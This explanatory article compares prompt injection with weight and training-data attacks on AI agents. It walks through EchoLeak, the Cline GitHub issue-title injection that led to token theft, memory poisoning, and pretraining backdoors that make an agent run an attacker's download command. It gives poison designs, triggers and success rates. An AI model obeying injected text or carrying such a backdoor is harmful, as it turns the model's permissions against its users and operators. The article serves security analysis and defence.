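# Compromised models in AI agents: how attacks on weights and training differ from prompt injection

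## What an AI agent is built from and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its text into actions, such as running a command on a computer, clicking on a web page or sending a message to a customer. Companies use agents to write software, answer queries and handle office work. An attacker can plant text where the agent will read it while it works. They can also tamper much earlier with the training data, the training process or the files that produced the model, so that the company deploys an agent that is already compromised. This second kind of attack changes the model and not just one task, but whether that makes it worse depends on what each attack requires and what effects it leaves behind, which in turn depend on how the agent is built.

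Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, treat an agent as a policy. A policy is a rule that takes an observation o (whatever the agent has in front of it at that moment) and gives a probability to each action it could take next. The agent draws its action a from those probabilities:

a ~ π(o; θ)

θ stands for the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they don't change between tasks. The observation does change, and it reaches the model as context, which is the text the model reads during one task: the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents, tool results, and stored notes.

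An agent repeats this step many times. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in which the model's output triggers an action, the result goes back into the context, and the model chooses again. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state across turns and carries out plans over a series of actions. So a sentence that enters the context at the second step can still influence the model's choices at the twentieth.

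An inference-time attack puts the attacker's text into the model's input, o, while the model is running and leaves its weights, θ, unchanged. An upstream compromise changes θ, or something else about the model, before deployment. Both can lead to the same action, so an investigator often can't tell which happened from a log of the agent's actions alone.

### From web text to a running task

Take an invented example, a company assistant that reads incoming email and files support tickets.

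Its model started with pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for efficient training. Nobody reads that much text before using it, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting it into the collection. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can also target one deliberately by buying some of the listed domains and replacing their content.

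The developer then turns this base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and people's ratings of the model's answers. The examples and ratings may come from many contributors, and NIST considers this stage vulnerable to poisoning too.

The company with the email assistant probably rented its model, or downloaded it from a public repository such as Hugging Face, rather than doing any of this itself. The model's maker could have planted something in it, and so could an outsider who took over the maker's account or opened a look-alike one. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* includes the outsider's route. It is published by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit whose lists of software risks are widely used.

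Next the company wants tickets in its own format, so it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. For an agent, that dataset consists of traces, which are recorded runs of observations and actions, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on. Here the observation is an email and the action is writing the right ticket. The company can buy traces, take them from a public collection, have its staff record them, or record a stronger "teacher" model doing the job. A dishonest vendor can include bad traces. If the company uses a teacher model, an attacker may be able to corrupt the traces without touching the dataset, by planting instructions in the pages the teacher visits. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights added to the base model. A company that uses a third party's adapter is trusting that party with the model's behaviour.

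Somebody must then store the model, perhaps convert it to another format or merge it with other models, and run it on a server. OWASP lists shared conversion and merging services, and the underlying cloud machines, as points of attack. Files distributed with the weights, such as the chat template that arranges messages into the text the model reads, can contain an attack even when the weights are clean. Every update to the assistant repeats some of these steps.

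Finally, the assistant reads email. Once it does, anyone who has the company's address can put text into its context. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. Later an employee asks the assistant to summarise the thread, an ordinary request that is enough to trigger the attack. The assistant follows the hidden instruction, collects earlier messages and attachments, and sends them out of the company under the employee's own permissions.

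### Prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors

The EchoLeak email is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in an email, web page, file or tool result. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A developer's instructions and a stranger's email are both text in the model's context. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website treats a visitor's input as part of a database command.

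Data poisoning and model poisoning both corrupt a model's weights. In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. NIST uses the separate term "model poisoning" for attacks in which someone who controls a model supplies it ready-made to others.

A poisoned model may simply be worse at its job, or slanted on some subject. A backdoor is more specific. It is learned behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and stays hidden otherwise, and the trigger can be a word, a pattern, a date or a situation. Boisvert and colleagues put this as a formula. Write t for the trigger, θ′ for the weights after the attack, N for the normal policy and M for the malicious one. Then:

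π(o; θ′) = M(o) if t is in o, and N(o) otherwise

The agent follows the malicious policy whenever the trigger appears in what it observes, and behaves normally otherwise. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* notes that such a change is hard to find by testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger t sees only the normal behavior N.

The formula also shows that a backdoor attacker who has already changed θ still needs the trigger t to appear in o. They can choose a trigger that will occur without their help, such as a date, or deliver one themselves. For the email assistant, that means sending an email, just as in a prompt injection. But the trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase rather than an instruction, so a filter that searches incoming mail for suspicious commands would not detect it.

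Real models only approximate the formula. Training makes the malicious action likely, but seldom certain, when the trigger is present, and it may slightly disturb the model's normal behaviour. Researchers use two percentages to measure how closely an attack matches the formula.

### Two success rates

The task success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly for its user. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

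Suppose the email assistant files the right ticket for 70 of 100 test emails, a task success rate of 70%. After someone puts a backdoor in the model, it files the right ticket for 69 of the same emails. A tester who knows the trigger then adds it to all 100, and in 85 cases the assistant sends the customer's details to an outside address, an attack success rate of 85%. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both rates are high, as they are here. A company that monitors only ticket accuracy would see a drop of one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

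The 85% applies only to emails that contain the trigger. If one email in 10,000 contains it and the company receives 20,000 emails a month, it can expect two triggered emails and, at 85% each, 1.7 leaks a month. A random sample of 100 emails would have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger, so a model with a very high attack success rate can still show no leaks in testing.

Prompt injection has no trigger, and its attack success rate is usually the share of trials in which the agent obeys the planted text after reading it. Studies also differ in what they count as a success. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack only when the agent uses the malicious action with the address the attacker chose, so that the data goes to the attacker's server. A looser study might count any attempt to send data. Attack success rates from different papers can't be compared without knowing how each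 was measured.

### Six questions for each attack

The same six questions apply to attacks ranging from a planted email to a tampered model file.

1. What access does the attacker need? NIST distinguishes control over some of the training data, control over the model itself, control over resources the model will read (documents, web pages), and the mere ability to send it queries.
2. When does the attack act? There are two dates to establish, the planting and the harm. They can be seconds apart, or years.
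3. What does it change? It may be the context of one task, the agent's stored notes, the weights, or the files around the weights.
4. How long does it last? Chu sorts attacks by whether they play out within a single call to the model, within a session, or across sessions through memory, and has a further class that includes attacks with a payload in the weights or training data.
5. How many users does it reach? One email reaches one company's assistant. A popular model with a backdoor reaches everyone who builds on it, though a tampered adapter made for a single customer goes no further than that customer.
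6. What removes it? Deleting an email is easy. Fine-tuning a model again may not be enough, since NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

An attack can have lasting effects without changing the model's weights. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and influenced its answers weeks later. Poisoning a model can be quick and require no insider. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from the people who talked to it, and they poisoned it in under 24 hours.

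It is still partly unclear how hard poisoning is. NIST says poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. Later in the same document, it says that poisoning generative models may be practical because an attacker may need to control only a small part of the dataset. Both statements can be true. Tay and the other real incidents NIST lists involved systems that kept updating on whatever the public sent them. A model trained once and then frozen gives outsiders fewer openings, although pretraining on web-scale data restores some of them.

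### How OWASP sorts these attacks

OWASP keeps one list of security risks for applications that use language models and another for agents. The current application list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first, supply chain fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. The agent list, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), ranks "agent goal hijack", its term for what happened in EchoLeak, first. Supply chain is again fourth, and memory and context poisoning is sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Invicti, 2026), a security vendor's account of the August edition, the application list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor.

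The ranks are weak evidence about which attack does more harm. In the August list, practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents count for the rest. Based on the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice injections or did not disclose them. The count also leaves out any backdoor that nobody has found.

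The agents' list also defines "supply chain" broadly. The definition, quoted in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026), covers models and weights, datasets, tools, plug-ins, other agents and update channels. Sotiropoulos's slides add prompts that an agent loads while it runs. For this entry, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of an exploit through a GitHub tool, in which misleading text steered the agent without changing the model. By the definitions above, that is a prompt injection. The model supply chain is narrower and covers the data, training, files, hosting and updates that produce and deliver the model.

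An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked. When NIST asked the public for information on agent security in January 2026, its notice in the Federal Register (2026) described attacks at training or inference time, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that may still behave in ways that threaten security. If an agent does something alarming, the cause may be a planted instruction, a backdoor, or poor training.

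## A prompt injection through a GitHub issue

In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The attacker apparently gained access by writing an instruction into the title of a GitHub issue, a public bug report that anyone with an account can file. An AI agent read the title and followed the instruction. Nobody altered a model, which makes the incident a good baseline for judging attacks on weights.

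### From an issue title to a published package

Cline's developers had set up the agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it ran whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, and it could use shell commands to run programs on its host machine. It could read Cline's code but not change it. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, adds in *Clinejection* (2026) that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and that the setup pasted each issue's title straight into the model's instructions.

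The route he describes starts with an issue title containing an instruction for the agent to install a software package. Installing the package runs the attacker's script on the agent's machine, without the model ever reading it. Jobs on that machine share a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later work, with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The script replaces files in the cache. When the nightly job later loads the replacements, code in them copies out the job's publishing tokens, which are passwords that let a program release software. One token was for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and two were for stores that distribute Cline's code-editor extension. All three could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

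Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January and got no answer. He had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository, where somebody seems to have seen it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened the issue on 28 January, with an injection copied from Khan's tests, and closed it five minutes later. Khan disclosed the attack publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0.

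None of these accounts includes a log of the agent obeying that issue. Cline says an attacker could use this route, but confirms only that the token was compromised. Khan saw nightly jobs fail between 31 January and 3 February with signs of a tampered cache, but he only presumes that whoever published the package had exploited the same flaw. The injection is still by far the most likely explanation, because the issue, the failed jobs and the use of the token happened in the order this attack would require.

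Version 2.3.0 added one line, which installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. It reached people who installed or updated Cline through npm during the eight hours it was available. The figure of 4,000 comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) and refers to downloads, not machines as in the headline that LWN relayed, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of machines may well be lower, because one developer or build server can download a package several times.

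Opinions differ on how much harm this did. Cline points out that OpenClaw is legitimate software, and its advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026), rates the severity as low. Likhith notes that OpenClaw has broad access to the machine, keeps running in the background, and remains after the user removes Cline. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter making a point. The low rating may be fair for what happened, but a less restrained attacker could have used the token to publish almost anything. Khan puts Cline's user base in the millions, and the tokens for its extension were exposed too.

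To repair the damage, Cline published a clean version, revoked the right token, took the cache out of its publishing jobs, and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Users had to update Cline and uninstall OpenClaw. None of this involved retraining or replacing Claude.

*SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes agents as having a supply chain that they assemble at run time. Developers of a conventional program list its libraries before release and can check each one, but nobody can list in advance all the documents, tools and packages an agent will pick up while it works. For example, Cline's agent could install a package that nobody at Cline had chosen, because a stranger's bug report recommended it. The attack then spread through the ordinary software supply chain to people who had never dealt with the agent, but it did not affect the model supply chain that produced Claude.

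### Why the model followed the instruction

Instructions and data reach a model through the same channel, so developers insert tags to mark which parts of the context come from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train the model to give tool results less authority. Cline's setup lost this protection because it placed the issue title inside the instructions, though correct tags might not have helped much.

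In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models identify who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, to recognise the tag. Since only the tags differed, the probe could not learn anything about style. They then applied it to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With no tags, it gave 83%. When the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's words, it still gave 85%, so the text's style had more influence than its tag.

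The effect seen in that single chat about gardening also showed up in attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, injections succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about the speaker, and 70% when it measured the most. This is only a correlation, but a test with harmful chat requests gives better evidence that style is a cause. Ye and colleagues added text imitating the model's reasoning to the requests, and the attack worked 61% of the time. When they reworded the same arguments without the imitation, it worked 10% of the time.

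Web developers can prevent SQL injection, which NIST compares to prompt injection, by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so this defence does not work against prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes detectors, special training and data markings as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it.

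*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in the same internal space and nothing enforces a separation. Current designs therefore can't guarantee protection. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, which depends heavily on who is attacking.

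### What filters and restricted permissions achieve

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final reply. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

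Cline's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which obeyed the injected title every time in Khan's tests. This is compatible with the competition's rate, which averages over all the failed drafts. A real attacker needs only one text that works and can then reuse it. Participants did break Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and when the organisers reran successful attacks on the more robust models, at least half worked again. Khan's text was also placed among the model's instructions, whereas the competition's attackers had to deliver theirs through emails, files and web pages.

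AI attackers are now more persistent than human ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the target model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so it could not resist just by recognising danger. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full budget. It succeeded in 99 against each of three open-weight models. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack instead, it had almost no success against Argon in 150 tries. A low attack success rate may therefore not last as attackers improve.

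For these tests the team turned off Google's external defences, such as filters that screen text before or after the model handles it. Without those defences, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a separate trial with the defences on, the team broke the same model in 6 of 80 scenarios, using no more than 25 tries. The two results don't show how much the defences helped, because the second trial used different scenarios, a weaker attacking model and far fewer tries. Work from 2025 also gives reason for caution about filters. As Kurakin and colleagues recount, Nasr and colleagues took twelve defences with reported attack success rates near zero and got past them more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks.

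Restricting an agent's permissions limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool. This partly worked at Cline. The agent could not change the source code, and a later audit found no unauthorised changes, but shell access and the shared cache provided a way around the restriction. Khan advised letting the agent read files and run only the GitHub commands it needed. An injected title could then have produced a misleading comment or a wrongly sorted issue, but not a stolen token. Limiting which internet addresses the agent could reach might also have stopped the attack, and such limits apply equally to an agent with a backdoor.

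The evidence for permissions is mostly this kind of reasoning from cases. Dziemian and colleagues call for limits on what agents can do, but their competition did not measure the effect of any. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can still misuse a tool it is entitled to use. For example, an assistant that must send email can send the wrong email. A second model can check each action first, but if it reads the same planted text, an attacker can try to fool it too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

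### When injected text stays in memory

The attack's consequences outlasted the Cline agent's run, although people often describe inference-time attacks as temporary. The agent's context did not persist, because each run started afresh on a temporary machine. But the stolen token still worked on 17 February, almost three weeks after the injected issue appeared, and OpenClaw stayed on users' machines until they removed it.

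Injected text can also outlast the session in which the agent first read it. Many agents save notes, past conversations or records of finished tasks, then search this memory in later sessions and add whatever seems relevant to the context. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets harmful text into this memory. The agent then reads it again days or weeks later, perhaps during an unrelated task, when the original web page or email is gone.

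The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory store. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, uses only ordinary queries, worded so that the agent writes the harmful record itself. Chu reports that 98.2% of its injections entered memory, and Yang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 76.8%. Such an attack harms other people only if the agent shares one memory among its users. Yang and colleagues also describe AgentPoison, which has success rates above 80% and plants records that the agent retrieves only when a trigger appears in a later query. Running the same model with an empty memory would help distinguish such an attack from a backdoor in the weights.

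Memory is easier to repair than weights because it consists of separate records. An operator can read them, delete the bad ones, or restore a copy from before the attack, and the model's weights remain unchanged. A compromise in the weights can't be deleted this way because training spreads what a model has learned across billions of numbers. The operator must retrain the model or replace it with a copy known to be clean. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, describes a compromise during training as "frozen in the model".

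Wiping an agent's entire memory is reliable but removes the context that made the agent useful, as the same essay notes. Replacing old conversations with a summary may preserve the injection. Deleting only the poisoned records requires finding them, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that statistical filters miss records that look normal individually and mislead only through the links between them. Chu warns that there may be no visible anomaly either when the text enters memory or when it takes effect, and found no benchmark in the surveyed work that tests attacks across sessions. The success rates above come from individual attack papers, and nobody has a good estimate of how long poisoned records survive in working systems.

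An agent may also have copied the text into files, a shared wiki or messages to other agents, so the text can return after the agent's memory is wiped. Replacing the model does not help if the new one reads the old memory. If a company later fine-tunes a model on its agent's stored records, the injected text can influence the weights.

The six questions have these answers for the Cline incident, with memory poisoning alongside:

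| Question | Cline incident | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What access does the attacker need? | A GitHub account | A way to put text into something the agent saves |
| When does it act? | Issue on 28 January, package on 17 February | In any later session that retrieves the text |
| What does it change? | The context of one task, then a build cache and an npm package | The agent's stored records |
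| How long does it last? | One run for the injection; until removal for OpenClaw | Until someone deletes the text and its copies |
| How many users does it reach? | About 4,000 downloads | One user, or everyone who shares the memory |
| What removes it? | New tokens, a clean release and uninstalling OpenClaw | Deleting the records or restoring an earlier copy |

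## Poisoned web text that gives an agent a backdoor

The text that fooled Cline's agent reached it while it was working. An attacker can also publish text on the web long before an agent exists, then wait for a developer to collect it and train a model on it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) was the first to show that such text can give an agent a backdoor that runs an attacker's command on the user's machine. The backdoor survived all the later training that turned the model into an agent. In the largest model, it worked on 92.7% of test prompts with one trigger and on 10.5% with another.

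### How the researchers planted the backdoor

In this scenario, the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or chat template, or how the developer will train it after pretraining.

The malicious action is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The model learns only this command, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they can decide what the attack does months after the developer has released the model.

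Hu and colleagues tried a rare trigger and an ordinary one. The rare trigger is a string of characters that people almost never type. An attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, much as in a prompt injection. The ordinary trigger is any file path (the location of a file on a computer) that contains the name of a particular AI company. That company's machines would be full of such paths, so its employees would set off the backdoor by asking the agent to work on their files. The company couldn't filter out the trigger, because the agent needs to read the paths to do its job.

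The poison also came in two forms. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Declarations are ordinary technical writing that mentions the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. One is a programmer's note about a routine fix, which mentions in passing that something at a certain file path now runs the command as an installation step. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write both kinds on 10,000 topics, in styles such as manuals, forum answers and lists of changes. They varied everything except the link so that the model would learn it and not some accidental feature of the documents.

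The researchers mixed the poison into FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of the mixture. The models use the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 and have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In three stages of clean post-training, they learned first from example answers, about half of them on terminal commands, then from pairs of better and worse replies chosen for safety, and finally by reinforcement learning that rewarded commands for completing a task. This produced a command-line agent, which takes a request in plain English and answers with a command for the computer to run. The researchers trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, because chance can change the outcome of training.

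### Success by model size and training stage

The table shows results for declarations at the full 0.1%, after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three models, and the ranges are from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Trigger | Model size | Prompts where any of 32 runs succeeded | Range | Single runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
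| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

On average, larger models had stronger backdoors with both triggers. But the ranges are wide, and with the ordinary trigger, the strongest backdoor in a 0.6-billion-parameter model was stronger than the weakest in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

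The backdoor worked more often after the models were trained on example answers. Straight after pretraining, the three copies of the 4-billion-parameter model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. They produced the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Training on example answers taught them the format and raised the average to 92.0%. It stayed almost level after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). With the rare trigger, the figures at the same four stages were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

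Demonstrations hardly worked. In the 4-billion-parameter models, they reached 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The more effective declarations are also harder to filter out, because they look like any other technical document, whereas a filter can search for text laid out like a conversation with an assistant. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites the way of replying that a demonstration teaches but never corrects the knowledge that a declaration teaches. They did not test this explanation directly. The declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so variety may account for some of the gap.

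The ordinary trigger worked about as well on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After training on example answers, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from those documents. The models had learned a general pattern, so a blocklist of the poisoned documents' paths would not have helped.

Ordinary testing gave almost no sign of the backdoor. On 300 everyday requests for terminal commands, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from the test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs. Clean models never produced it, with or without a trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, the agents poisoned with declarations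 began their commands with the right word for 67.2% of requests, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They matched the reference command exactly for 11.5% of requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

### What the success rates measure

The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the malicious command appeared in any of the answers. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, because it encounters the trigger over many turns and with many users, and the attacker needs the backdoor to work only once. For a single request, though, the single-run rates in the paper's appendix are a better guide. In the 4-billion-parameter models, these are 50.9% for the ordinary trigger and 1.8% for the rare one.

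Comparing the two measures shows how unevenly the rare trigger works. If every run had the same 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

The actual figure is 10.5%, not 44%, so the trigger seems to do nothing on most prompts and to work fairly often on a few. On prompts where it worked at least once, it worked in about one run in six. An attacker would therefore gain more from getting the trigger into many different requests than from repeating one.

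Hu and colleagues searched the agents' answers for the command but didn't run it. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check a sample. By its assessment, 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one would have worked. The agents handled one request at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how the backdoor would behave in the middle of a long task.

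Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% probably comes from the requests used to test the two triggers. The test prompts for the ordinary trigger ask the agent to set something up, and an example in the paper tells it to use a remote setup script, which is close to what the malicious command does. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything, so the agent had to produce a command unrelated to its task. Hu and colleagues report no test of the same setup requests with a different name in the path, so it is unclear how far the models were reacting to the company's name and how far to a request for a setup script.

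The rare trigger also has a practical disadvantage. An attacker who can put it in front of the agent could put a prompt injection there instead, without poisoning anything. Poisoning is worthwhile only if it works where an injection fails, and Hu and colleagues did not compare the two. With the ordinary trigger, unlike with a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to reach the agent at all.

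### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Poisoning 0.1% of a training set becomes much harder as the set grows. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 short documents for 100 billion tokens. At 11 trillion tokens, the estimate that NIST cites for a very large model, 0.1% would be about 55 million documents of the same length. The attack would be far more practical if it took a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the training set.

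Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same for a simpler backdoor. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. In the main comparison, larger models received more clean text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100.

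There is a large difference between needing a fixed number of poisoned documents and needing a fixed share of the training data. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smaller training set and 0.00016% of the larger one. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

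Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could explain why 20 times as much clean text did not dilute the poison. They saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and again when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The pattern may not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about another fine-tuning attack, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, and concludes that the share of poisoned examples mattered there.

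It is still unknown whether a fixed number of poisoned documents can give an agent a backdoor. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, all three models were trained on the same amount of text. The number and the share of poisoned documents therefore both stayed constant as the models grew, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The researchers also trained some models with less poison, but only once for each setting. In the model with 4 billion weights, the rare trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents.

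The paper's claim that the attack still works at one part in 200,000 is based on the last figure, which represents about 14 of 1,000 prompts and only 0.07% of single runs. The same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But it is tiny, and some of the more heavily poisoned models produced the command without the trigger on up to 1.0% of prompts.

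Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five models, across all three sizes and both triggers. After post-training, none of the five produced the command. This conflicts with Souly and colleagues' result less directly than it seems to, because Hu's documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. By volume of text, Souly's 250 documents are closer to Hu's 2,500, which total 500,000 tokens. The gibberish in Souly's attack is also probably easier to learn than an exact command containing a web address, and Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining attacks before any post-training.

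The remaining low-poison runs are too erratic to show whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Neither rule would produce that pattern, which is mostly a sign that one training run per setting is not enough. Souly's result is good evidence that simple backdoors need few documents, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred can make an agent run a command.

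### Why a commercial model might differ

Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Three sizes are limited evidence for this, though, since the largest models have hundreds of times as many weights. Commercial agents also go through far more post-training than the models in this study, whose preference training took under half an hour and whose reinforcement learning used 200 tasks. Many developers now add a stage of especially high-quality data after the main pretraining, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. In Souly's German-switching experiment, further training on clean web text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

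A bigger uncertainty is whether the poison would get into the training data at all. Hu and colleagues assume it would. They added it to FineWeb after FineWeb's makers had cleaned the collection, so it never had to pass their filters. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe outsiders' attempts at pretraining poisoning as "spray and pray". An outsider can't control whether a document survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether the model learns the intended behavior from it. An insider who could study the filters would have better odds.

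There is some evidence that outsiders can get enough poisoned text into training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawling pipelines. Hu and colleagues think their declarations would be especially hard to filter out because they look like ordinary prose. That is true of any single document, but all 500,000 contain the same command and the same unfamiliar web address, and a developer could look for that repetition. It would be much harder to notice in only 2,500 documents, but so far the backdoor has barely worked with that few.

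The experiment also covers only one malicious action, a fixed command, which is one of the easier things to block. The restrictions that would have limited the damage at Cline work here too, and an operator can have a person confirm risky commands. If the attacker loses control of the web address, the command stops fetching their script, even though the backdoor is still in the weights. None of this would help much against a coding agent that had learned to write subtly insecure software, a case that Hu and colleagues consider particularly worrying but did not test.

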